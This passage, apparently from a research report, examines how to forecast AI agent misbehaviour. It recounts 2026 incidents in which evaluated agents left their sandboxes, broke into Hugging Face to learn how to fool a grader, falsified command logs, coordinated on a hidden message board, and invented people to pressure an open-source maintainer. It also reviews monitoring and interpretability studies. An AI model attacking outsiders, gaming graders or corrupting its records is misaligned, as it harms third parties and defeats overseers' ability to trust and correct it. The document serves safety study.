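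Across the three situations, the average gap in realism between the audits and their source sessions varied by less than two percentage points, while the rate of the behaviour under test ranged from 1% to 94%.

A low win rate is not conclusive either, since an agent that can recognise a test may still behave normally in it. The surest check is to compare how often the agent misbehaves in the replica and in real use. Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4 by having it replay its own internal coding sessions with the tool simulator. The rates of several kinds of misalignment were similar to those in the real sessions, which is better evidence for the simulator than the 49.5% figure. However, in this case the simulator could follow the model's own recorded path. Williams and colleagues also forecast the rates for GPT-5.5, but did not report how those forecasts compared with its real use.

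## Incidents in which agents under test reached real systems

An agent in a tool simulator can't damage anything, because its commands never run. Other tests do run the agent's commands, and in 2026 agents in several of these tests attacked computers and people outside the test.

Under the 3/n rule, ruling out a harm that occurs in a share p of sessions takes about 3/p clean sessions. If p is the true rate, that many sessions will contain three cases on average. A rarer harm takes more sessions to rule out, but the expected number of cases stays at three. These cases hurt nobody in a simulation, but in a live test the tester causes the harm that the test was meant to forecast, unless someone is watching closely enough to stop the first attempt.

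### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI used ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string called a flag. In Hubinger's terms, this was a test of what the models could do, so OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work. OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from each other.

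According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the public internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they took control of parts of its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had found an improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files over it. About 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

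The agents were trying to get a good score. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They had worked out the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed a grader would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained improperly. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how this grader worked. OpenAI used no such grader, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags.

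OpenAI's report describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how to fool the grader. The difference matters for prediction because an agent that tries to deceive its overseers is a threat in more situations than one that looks up answers.

Impossible tasks were a major factor. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents that reasoned for longer were also more likely to take part, and OpenAI had let some of them reason for much longer than its products allow.

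Such tasks also occur outside badly built tests. The coding agent with the stuck release, for example, can't complete its task properly that evening.

### Warnings and unreliable records

OpenAI had evidence of this behaviour two months earlier. In May, agents in training were leaving messages for each other, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI investigated again after an outage in early July, made some fixes, and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

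Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents four days later.

OpenAI has since searched the reasoning and outputs of millions of earlier training and evaluation runs. It found that cheating and probing of the surrounding software had both become more common during the training that produced the internal model. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI could find this evidence in existing transcripts, without a replica, but by then it knew what to look for.

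The transcripts were not entirely reliable either. Of the about 1,300 that Wijk and colleagues had, at least 96 contained command results that an agent had falsified. All the cases they noticed were small, obvious experiments, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, though the two accounts may refer to different logs. Most replica tests depend on someone reading a record of what the agent did, and these agents were working on ways to corrupt that record.

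The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to read it. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators also can't rule out that it misled them on purpose. They had six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could redact non-public information, though they say OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what they mark in the text.

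### A test with the internet switched on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately let its agents use the live internet to download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a security challenge inside a simulated network. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the machines and stopped all the runs within about an hour.

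In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, which involved Anthropic's model Mythos 5, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

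| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models, together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

These shares are rough. By the 3/n rule, 44 clean runs are compatible with a rate of almost 7%, even if the five models are all alike. The nine runs with Mythos 5 were also not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts that later agents found and used.

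Errors in the test also contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat going beyond the intended scope as the only way to solve the challenge. But agents sometimes went beyond that scope even when they had everything they needed for the intended solution.

According to OpenAI's account of the test, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits. AISI adds that nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against people. An explicit rule might have helped, as it did with two of the three models in Lim and Neo's test of write-protected files. But it might also have failed, since agents in ExploitGym were told to use only the intended flaw and discussed this rule at length while working to get around it.

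Other developers had similar incidents. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that Anthropic had found breaches going back to April. The breaches involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and happened because testers had misconfigured the evaluations. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The security firm Irregular was running the tests in cases involving Meta and Google. CyberScoop reported, alongside AISI's disclosure, that a private cybersecurity tester had seen models exploit parts of the open internet.

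A test can do real damage even if its agents never break out of a sandbox. AISI's agents used access that AISI had given them, and Anthropic's could do harm because of mistakes in the set-up. A company that tests its coding agent on a simulated stuck release could make the same kind of mistake by leaving one real password in the copied repository.

### The same behaviour in a full simulation

In September, AISI published a test of whether GPT-6 Astra would carry out an attack like the one by Mythos 5. This time, other models simulated the result of every tool call, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The maintainers the agent could attack did not exist, so AISI could let it finish.

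The Next Web reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that a pre-release version of Astra completed an attack on targets outside its scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for such an attack, and OpenAI's cyber filters were again off. According to Socket, Astra also invented identities, and it sometimes asked for permission and then continued without human approval.

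Unlike the live test, the simulation can compare models without consequences for people outside the test. But the rates it produces depend on how the simulated people behave. A real maintainer refused the code from Mythos 5. If simulated maintainers are easier to persuade than real ones, more attacks will succeed in the simulation than in reality. If they are harder to persuade, the agent may try more extreme methods.

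GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both tests, which allows a rough comparison of the simulation with live runs. It acted outside its scope in 1 of 35 live runs (2.9%) and completed an attack in 6.3% of simulated ones. With so few live runs, the true live rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 15%. The two rates are therefore compatible, but the simulated rate could still be wrong by a factor of several. The rates also measure different things, because Sol's two out-of-scope actions in the live test may not have amounted to a completed attack.

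OpenAI's own tests ranked the models the other way round. In one, quoted by Socket, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also presents Astra as less likely than Sol to violate restrictions. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had announced that it would train its models more heavily against harming outsiders. Astra may have learned to respect boundaries in situations like those in OpenAI's test but not in the one AISI invented. That would be an ordinary out-of-distribution failure, though differences in prompts or grading could also explain the conflicting results.

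Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The gap between 0% and 29.2% supports that warning.

### Whether the agents thought they were in a test

An agent that attacks a company it believes is imaginary may not attack one it believes is real. Predicting an agent's behaviour from an incident therefore requires knowing what the agent believed about its situation.

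The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew that they were in an evaluation. Many named themselves after their tasks, and they had read the paper describing the benchmark and planned around its grader. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical, so they probably did not think Hugging Face was part of the exercise. An earlier article in Fortune (2026) had suggested that the agents may not have considered their work cheating.

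The agents knew they were being tested, apparently knew that the target was real, and attacked it anyway. This is almost the reverse of the treacherous turn, because they misbehaved in order to pass the test. A developer who assumes that agents always look safer when they know they are being tested would have misread this case.

It is less clear what such an agent would do when nobody is grading it, since it might then have no reason to cheat. But a coding agent usually has something that resembles a grader, such as an automated test suite that its code must pass. After training on enormous numbers of graded tasks, it may also treat any assignment as graded.

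AISI can't say when the agent in its own incident understood that its actions had real effects, or how far it believed the scenario was fictional. Its early analysis found mixed evidence. If the agent thought the maintainer was real, the incident is direct evidence of what it will do to real people. If it thought the maintainer was fictional, the incident is weaker evidence of its attitude to real people, but the agent may make the same mistake after release. GPT-5.2, for example, mistook about 5% of real conversations for tests. An agent willing to deceive anyone it considers fictional would be dangerous even if it made this mistake much less often.

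AISI returned to the question of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did in a separate analysis on 23 October 2026.

### From an incident to a rate

These incidents show that agents will attack real organisations without being asked. Until July 2026, a sceptic could reasonably object that such behaviour occurred only in contrived simulations. Estimating how often it will occur in ordinary use requires more information.

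The number of comparable sessions is missing. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in the July evaluations, and about 1,200 of them reached the message board. On the day of the attack, 533 were active there, and over 90% of those quickly joined the attack. Most of them joined a project that others had already begun, so the attack should not be counted as 700 independent decisions to attack a company. Agents had also created similar message boards in May and June, so it would be wrong to dismiss the attack as the work of one unusual agent.

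The incident also occurred under conditions far from those of a released product. OpenAI later built a test to measure how often a model working on ExploitGym compromises infrastructure outside its task. Replacing the bare evaluation prompt with the harness and system prompt from OpenAI's products could reduce this rate by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also found that its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky commands before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined.

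These results are preliminary, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in them. "Could fall" also describes the most favourable comparison. But if the factor is roughly right, the harness matters more than most differences between models. Testers have to include it to forecast ordinary use, but have good reason to leave it out when measuring what the model is capable of. One run can't do both, and the tests that led to these incidents were designed to measure capability.

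The risk that remains after a reduction of that size depends on the original rate. If, for example, agents compromised outside systems in half of all runs under the bare prompt, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 1 run in 200. That is a lot for a large service, although few customers will assign tasks like those in ExploitGym.

According to The Decoder's summary, METR says a full investigation of such an incident should establish, among other things, whether the agent would have done something worse under other circumstances and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. The agreement with OpenAI excluded both questions from the independent investigation. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI also limited the investigators to the days around the attack. They could not experiment on the internal model because it was no longer available. Such an incident happens once,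 under one set of conditions, and without access to the model nobody can vary those conditions to see which mattered.

### How the testers changed their practice

OpenAI shut down ExploitGym on 20 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all use of the internal model. It now requires agents doing high-risk work to run in isolated virtual machines with two separate layers of network controls and no direct or indirect internet access. Other research agents can fetch live pages only in approved cases. OpenAI also uses its own models to look for weaknesses in these barriers.

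It now treats internal use as deployment and has extended its alignment tests to models that it uses only internally. The model behind most of the attack was never going to be released to customers, so a test scheduled shortly before release would have come too late or not at all.

AISI drew similar conclusions. It now requires test designers to justify internet access, and it is adding software that monitors runs and can block actions in real time. It also checks that tasks can be solved in the intended way, and it designs tests on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its remit. On 1 October, it published an update on these changes and the remaining work.

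Most of these measures make tests safer by making them less like deployment. A deployed coding agent can usually reach the internet, so a lack of access is a clue that it is being tested. Kovařík's argument that some situations are too expensive to stage becomes stronger as testers stop using real ones. AISI hopes to avoid some of this with fine-grained controls that keep enough access for realism. Monitoring need not change anything the agent can see, and a fast enough monitor might limit a live test to one attempted harm instead of three completed ones.

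OpenAI is relying heavily on such monitoring. Another model now reads the reasoning and actions of agents in training and evaluation and alerts staff to signs of deception, sabotage or attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI aims to notify someone within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

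That estimate depends on how openly the agents reasoned. They wrote explicitly about deceiving the grader. They also tried to falsify their commands and logs, but Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the agents were interested in manipulating their written reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less informative, so it would give the same monitor less evidence.

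## Small-model experiments on predicting unseen behaviour

Researchers who study small models can train hundreds of them on data that fit two different rules, predict from each model's internals which rule it learned, and then check the prediction on inputs where the two rules give different answers. After the attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, nobody could rerun the agents under other conditions to see what they would have done.

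### Two rules that fit the same training data

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to label strings of brackets as true or false. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. Under the nesting rule, each closing bracket must also close one that is already open. If o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols, and the string has n symbols, then the rules are

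counting: o(n) = c(n)

nesting: o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n

The string "(())" is true under both rules, and "())" is false under both. The string ")(" is true under the counting rule because it has one bracket of each kind, but false under the nesting rule because o(1) = 0 and c(1) = 1 after the first symbol. The researchers trained the models only on strings for which both rules give the same answer, and held back 1,000 strings like ")(" for the test.

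The coding agent may likewise have learned to get approval either whenever the project requires it or only when a colleague might object, and its ordinary work would not show which.

All 270 models labelled at least 99% of familiar strings correctly, but their labels for the held-back strings varied widely. Sixty-six models labelled every held-back string true, as a pure counting rule would. Another 28 labelled at least 90% of them false, close to what a pure nesting rule would do, and most of the rest fell in between. Models of the same size, trained with the same settings, could differ by more than 90 percentage points on the held-back strings because of chance differences in their starting weights or the order of their training data.

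### Reading the rule from attention patterns

A transformer uses components called attention heads to move information between positions in a text. The model labels a bracket string at its end, where each head divides its attention among the symbols. Researchers can measure how much attention each symbol receives.

Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that track nesting violations. In "())", the third position is a violation because more brackets have closed than opened by that point. A head tracks violations if it gives every violation more attention than every other position, or gives every violation less. The researchers flagged a model if any of its heads did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both violations and other positions. Counting brackets does not require locating violations, so such a head suggests that the model has learned something about nesting.

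Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of the flagged ones followed the nesting rule, meaning that they labelled more than half of the held-back strings false. But the flag caught only 68% of the models that followed the rule, so the absence of such a head is much weaker evidence than its presence. The one-layer models had no such heads, and none of them learned nesting.

The researchers also tested how well different kinds of information predict the rule for models they had set aside. They scored each predictor by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen other model. Guessing gives 0.5.

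| Information used for the prediction | New models, familiar training settings | New models, unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a head tracks violations | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the predictor had already seen models with the same settings, the settings alone predicted behaviour better than any signal from inside the model. The settings became almost useless for a combination of depth and weight decay (a penalty on large weights during training) that the predictor had not seen. The internal signals also weakened but remained informative. A developer's next agent will usually come from a new training recipe, so the right-hand column is more relevant.

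The middle row suggests that prediction may not depend on understanding. None of the five statistics, such as how much attention falls on the last tenth of the string, refers to nesting. Yet a standard learning algorithm given these statistics did about as well as the researchers did with a pattern they could explain.

### A pattern that predicts a rule and works against it

Li and colleagues then asked whether the violation-tracking heads cause the nesting behaviour. There were two main types of these heads. Violation-detecting heads always favour violations. Sign-matching heads favour violations only if the last position in the string is itself a violation, and otherwise favour the other positions. Of the models with violation-tracking heads, 81% had only sign-matching ones.

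The researchers forced every head in a model to spread its attention evenly and tested the model again. Models with violation-detecting heads became worse at nesting, as one would expect if they relied on those heads, whereas models with sign-matching heads became better at it. The sign-matching pattern had correctly marked these models as following the nesting rule, even though it made them follow the rule less well.

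For this comparison, the researchers sorted the heads by what they did on the held-back strings. The choice matters because a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on unfamiliar ones. When they sorted the heads by behaviour on familiar strings instead, spreading the attention evenly tended to reduce nesting for both types. Someone with only the familiar strings could therefore have predicted the rule correctly and still misjudged what the heads would do.

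Causal tests on familiar strings were also misleading. Spreading the attention evenly reduced accuracy on these strings by only 0.6% on average, which would suggest that the attention patterns hardly matter, but the same change had large effects on the held-back strings. The effects on the two kinds of string had a correlation of only 0.24 across models. The researchers suggest that the models contain backup mechanisms that can take over on familiar strings but fail on unfamiliar ones.

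They compare their approach to genetics, where red hair is correlated with an unusual response to painkillers, although nobody thinks the hair causes it. The comparison is fair, but such a correlation may not hold outside the population in which it was measured. If a pattern does not help produce the behaviour, a change in training could remove the pattern and leave the behaviour intact.

### A shortcut that familiar inputs never reveal

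Eighteen of the models followed neither rule on the held-back strings. They labelled a string true if its first symbol was an opening bracket and false otherwise. All eighteen had one layer and no weight decay.

On familiar strings, this shortcut would correctly classify every true string and about half of the false ones, for an overall accuracy of 75%. The 18 models scored at least 99% on those strings, so they must have been doing something else. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is left over from early training. Many other one-layer models seem to have used it for a time during training, and a model may later learn to override the shortcut on its training strings without losing it.

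The attention test would have correctly classified these models as "not nesting", but an engineer who had considered only nesting and counting would then have wrongly concluded that they were counting. A behavioural test could also have misled a tester who tried only the string ")(", because the shortcut and the nesting rule both label it false, so the models would have appeared to be nesting. A string such as "())(" distinguishes the two rules, because the shortcut labels it true and the nesting rule labels it false. Similarly, an agent could pass one staged scenario by following a rule that fails in the next.

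### The same idea with English questions

The researchers repeated the experiment with 79 larger models that turn statements into questions. Given "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", a model should produce "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" It could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, because the two are the same word in every training sentence. They differ in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" and moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

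This time the researchers looked for a head that gives more than a fifth of its attention to the main clause's auxiliary just before the model writes the question. They found such a head in 59 of the models. The reported success rates imply that about 45 of those 59 (76%) followed the main-clause rule on new sentences, compared with about 8 of the 20 models without such a head (40%). The AUROC was 0.76. The models shared one architecture and one set of training settings, so only their internals could have distinguished them in advance.

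The prediction is useful but far from decisive, since guessing that every model follows the main-clause rule would have been right for about 67% of them. Disabling the heads changed the models' behaviour on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average, so these heads don't seem to produce or suppress the rule.

### Predicting whether one model's answer is right

A company with a single coding agent can't compare it with hundreds of similar models. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied a case closer to the company's in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They took one model, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, about 400 times the size of the question-forming models, and tried to predict which of its answers would be wrong after a change in the input that should make no difference.

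One of their five tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The model could solve it by checking whether the price is above the lower bound, checking whether it is below the upper one, and combining the results. To find where the model stores these intermediate results, the researchers copy parts of its activations from one input to another. Suppose the bounds are $3 and $8, and the item costs $5 in one input and $9 in the other. If the researchers have found the part that stores whether the price is below the upper bound, copying it from the $9 input into the $5 input should change the answer from yes to no.

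Once they have located such a variable, they can use it for prediction in two ways.

In counterfactual simulation, they take the variable's value from the new input and insert it into k familiar inputs that the model has answered correctly. Each time, they work out what the answer should now be and check whether the model gives it:

score = (number of insertions that give the expected answer) / k

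If an unfamiliar currency sign has garbled the value, many insertions will fail, and the method predicts a wrong answer.

In value probing, researchers train a simple classifier on familiar inputs to tell the variable's possible values apart, such as "below" and "not below", then apply it to the new input. If the classifier isn't confident about any value, they predict that the model will answer incorrectly. Value probing takes less computation because it doesn't require rerunning the model for every insertion.

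Neither method needs examples of wrong answers, unlike an ordinary correctness probe, which learns to separate the activations behind right answers from those behind wrong ones.

The other tasks were completing a sentence with the right name, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice exam questions and following an instruction. The researchers changed the inputs of each task in two ways, for instance by adding typos or rewording the prompt. Counterfactual simulation gave the best predictions for 8 of the 10 changes. On average, it improved AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods, which include probes and the model's confidence in its output.

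A comparison with features that nobody had tested causally is more relevant here. Researchers usually place the probe at the last position of the prompt.

| AUROC after a change in the input | Probe at the last position | Same probe on causally tested features | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in a different currency | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Names from a different language | 0.61 | 0.81 | >0.99 |
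| Factual questions in a different language | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Exam questions with distracting text | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Instruction task with longer input | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Moving the probe to causally tested features raised its AUROC from 0.71 to 0.78, averaged over all ten changes. All of this gain came from the price, name and fact tasks. The move made practically no difference in the other two tasks, probably because their causally relevant features are already at or near the last position.

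The price task shows that a probe's success on familiar inputs is a poor guide to its success on unfamiliar ones. With familiar prompts, the last-position probe had an AUROC of 0.955, and the probe on causally tested features did equally well. With a different currency, the last-position probe fell to 0.63 and the probe on causally tested features fell to 0.69. Counterfactual simulation fell much less, from 0.91 to 0.86.

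This is compatible with the bracket experiment, in which a pattern predicted a rule that it was working against, because the two studies asked different questions. Li and colleagues asked which of many models had learned a rule, and a by-product of learning the rule can be enough to identify them. Huang and colleagues asked whether one model would get a particular input right, where it helps to check that the steps leading to a right answer are still working.

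How well the method works is limited by how well the researchers understand the way the model solves the task. For the exam questions, which range from law to algebra, they knew little more than how a model handles the multiple-choice format. The model's confidence predicted its mistakes slightly better than counterfactual simulation did on familiar exam questions, and clearly better on the instruction task with longer inputs.

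### Harder tasks and weaker signals

Mathematical reasoning is somewhat closer to an agent's work because the model writes out a long solution. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) presents a competition in which entrants receive an olympiad problem, a model that has solved it and a kind of small change, such as different numbers. They have to say whether the model would still solve the problem after such a change.

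The organisers tried two simple methods on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. A probe on its activations was right 58% of the time (±7.5 points), barely better than guessing (50%), although a similar probe had scored over 0.9 on familiar price questions. A classifier that used signs of the model's confidence during its reasoning was right 69% of the time (±10 points). These results are baselines for the entrants to beat, and a more careful causal analysis might do much better.

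Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, measured how much each of about 79,000 connections inside Google's gemma-2-2b matters for adding two numbers, across 64 combinations of number lengths. A model that had really learned addition should use the same connections whether the longer number comes first or second. Gemma used noticeably different ones, and for some pairs of lengths its accuracy changed by more than 20 percentage points when the order was reversed.

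An engineer could use such a difference as a warning that good results on one kind of input may not extend to another. However, measuring it requires example problems of both kinds, with answers, and anyone who has those can test the model on them directly. The link between unstable connections and errors is also only a correlation.

### When a simplified model stops matching the original

Researchers who study a simplified model have to assume that it still behaves like the original on inputs they have not checked. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They built simplified versions that could still make predictions and counted how often these agreed with the originals on familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

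Their first models were two-layer transformers that predict the next symbol in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. To close a bracket correctly, the model must find the opening bracket that is still unmatched. Its attention head does this by comparing a list of numbers for the current position (the query) with a list for each earlier position (a key). The researchers simplified this step in three ways:

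- Dimension reduction keeps only the few directions in which keys and queries vary most.
- Clustering sorts the keys and queries into groups and replaces each with the centre of its group.
- One-hot attention gives all the attention to the best match and none to the others.

The first two depend on data, and the researchers fitted them to 1,000 training strings. The third requires no data.

With as few as four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on strings whose arrangement of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Simplifying the model by clustering led to a similar gap. The simplified versions seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and lost finer details that matter only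 for harder strings. When brackets were nested 11 or 12 deep, a version with eight dimensions failed, while the original often succeeded.

One-hot attention, by contrast, was slightly more accurate than the original on the deeper strings and matched it on everything else. So a simplified model can make the original look either less or more capable than it is, and good agreement on one kind of unfamiliar input does not guarantee agreement on another.

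Friedman and colleagues found the same problem in four-layer models that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the models on Java and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go, simplifying one attention head at a time. The simplified and original models' predictions matched less often in the new languages. The drop was largest for tasks that need exact information from earlier in the text, such as repeating a variable's name. For one head, the match rate on repeated words fell from 75% in Java to 61% in the other languages. The match rate did not clearly fall for Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because the surrounding code shows which bracket comes next.

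In the code experiment, the researchers counted only characters that the original model predicted correctly, so every disagreement was a mistake by the simplified model. The measure could therefore show the simplified model underestimating the original, but not overestimating it. The researchers also note that they changed only one component at a time, and that simplifying a whole circuit might widen the gaps.

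Underestimating how well a model generalises can be dangerous, because the ability that generalises may be harmful. For example, the coding agent may be able to hide a vulnerability in a programming language that the engineers left out when they built their simplified model. If the simplified model fails at this task, the engineers may wrongly conclude that the agent is harmless.

Friedman and colleagues expect that fitting the simplified model on unfamiliar inputs as well would help in some cases. But a feature can be essential for generalisation and account for little of the variation in a model's activations, so a method that keeps only the largest variation would still discard it. The engineers would also have to know which unfamiliar inputs to include.

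Researchers now build much more elaborate stand-ins for large models from sparse autoencoders and similar networks, some of which replace the processing in many layers at once. Barez and colleagues describe the same difficulty with these replacement models. Two networks can produce the same output through different computations, so a replacement may have extra circuits or be missing some of the original's. Failing to find a deception circuit in the replacement therefore doesn't show that the original has none.

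Barez and colleagues treat this as an open problem and suggest two approaches. Researchers could swap internal values in both networks and check that the outputs change in the same way, much as in the price task. Theorists could also try to prove a limit on how far the two computations can differ when the replacement reproduces the activations to a given accuracy. Li and colleagues provide some evidence that the worry is justified, citing several studies in which a sparse autoencoder's features depended heavily on its training data, or steering that worked on one kind of text failed on another. But neither group measured how far a sparse replacement drifts from its original on unfamiliar inputs, as Friedman and colleagues did for their small models.

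### Small models as predictors of large ones

A small model trained on the same data can also serve as a stand-in for a large one. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) asked whether a change in training data affects small and large models similarly. They trained language models of several sizes, from 40 million to 760 million parameters, on each of ten training sets, and measured every model's loss (how badly it predicts a text) on six test sets. If small models are good predictors of large ones, the training sets that give a small model a low loss should also give the largest model a low loss.

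The losses of small and large models were generally highly correlated, even when the small models had only 57 million parameters and took 1/175 as much computing to train as the largest. On two tests, the small models did no better than guessing, but their losses still tracked those of the large model, which did much better. The smallest models, trained with 1/370 as much computing, became unreliable on two of the six test sets, the question-answering sets SQuAD and TriviaQA. Predictions were also less reliable for individual test items than for averages, especially on SQuAD.

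A developer could use this to compare possible training sets with little compute. It is weak evidence about misbehaviour, because a model's average loss is a poor guide to which of two rules it will follow in a new situation. Among the bracket models, those with one layer never learned nesting, those with two layers leaned strongly towards it, and those with three layers varied widely, although all had the same training data and almost the same accuracy on familiar strings. Anyone who had trained only the one-layer models would have ruled out the nesting rule for the larger ones.

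The largest model in the language experiment is also small by current standards. Khaddaj and colleagues chose that size because it was the largest they had the resources to study. Each correlation is based on only ten training sets.

### Repeating the bracket experiment with a coding agent

Suppose a developer wants to know which approval rule its coding agent has learned. Following the bracket experiment, it would train many copies of the agent, look for internal patterns during ordinary work, and find out which patterns go with skipping the approval step. To link patterns to skipping, it would have to put at least some of the copies through a stuck release and watch what they do. The developer therefore needs a replica test before it can use the internal method, although it might then be able to predict the behaviour of further copies and what happens in situations nobody has staged.

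Unlike the small network that labels brackets, an agent in a replica test may be able to tell that it is being tested. If the copies of the agent recognise the staged release and behave well because of it, the developer will collect the wrong labels, and its predictor will learn to forecast how agents behave in tests rather than in deployment.

Training the copies is another obstacle. All the bracket models took at most about 25 hours of computing on a single modern chip, but nobody can train a frontier agent from scratch 270 times. The developer could briefly train many copies of one finished model instead, but because those copies share an origin, they may all have learned the same rule, leaving nothing to compare.

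Counterfactual simulation doesn't need copies, but it requires a tested account of how the model reaches its decision. Researchers have such an account for comparing a price with two bounds, but not for how an agent decides, over thousands of tokens, to skip an approval. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the right answer was also fixed in advance, and changing the currency sign never changed it. A change in an agent's situation may change what it ought to do, for example if a manager has authorised emergency releases.

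The developer would still have some of what these experiments relied on, including full access to the agent's activations and a great many ordinary sessions. Counterfactual simulation also works without examples of failure, which helps when misbehaviour is rare. The developer might therefore be able to check something narrower, such as whether the agent registers that an approval is missing when a new project records approvals in an unfamiliar format. Engineers could find where the agent's activations encode a missing approval in familiar projects, then insert the corresponding activations from the new project into familiar sessions and test whether they have the same effect. If they do not, the engineers have found a way the agent could skip the approval step by mistake. They would still not know whether an agent that registers the missing approval will wait for it.

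## Reading and changing internal states in large language models

Nobody has a tested account of how a large model decides to skip an approval step, so researchers usually take the simpler approach of looking for a direction in its activations that correlates with a type of behaviour. They can measure how far the activations lie along this direction, or push them further along it and see what the model does. Both methods require the direction to track the same behaviour in situations that the researchers did not use to find it.

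### When a probe works on new inputs

A probe can be as simple as the difference between two averages. More often, researchers collect activations from labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and fit a logistic regression. For an activation x, it calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

where p is the estimated probability that the request is harmful. The fitting procedure adjusts the direction w and the number b until p is high for the harmful examples and low for the others. The researchers then choose a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm.

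Suppose that the activations for harmful and harmless requests differ, on average, by a vector Δ. The probe separates the two groups by

w · Δ = |w| · |Δ| · cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and Δ. If a new kind of text turns Δ away from w, the gap shrinks. It disappears at 90 degrees, and beyond that the probe gives harmless requests the higher scores. A change that shifts all the activations equally is less serious. It leaves the ranking intact, but it can push every score past the threshold.

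A failed probe does not show that the model has lost the information. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites work in which a change of context rotates and rescales the direction for truth without destroying it. A probe fitted to the new context could still find it. But the engineers would need labelled examples from that context, and they have none for a misbehaviour that nobody has yet seen in deployment.

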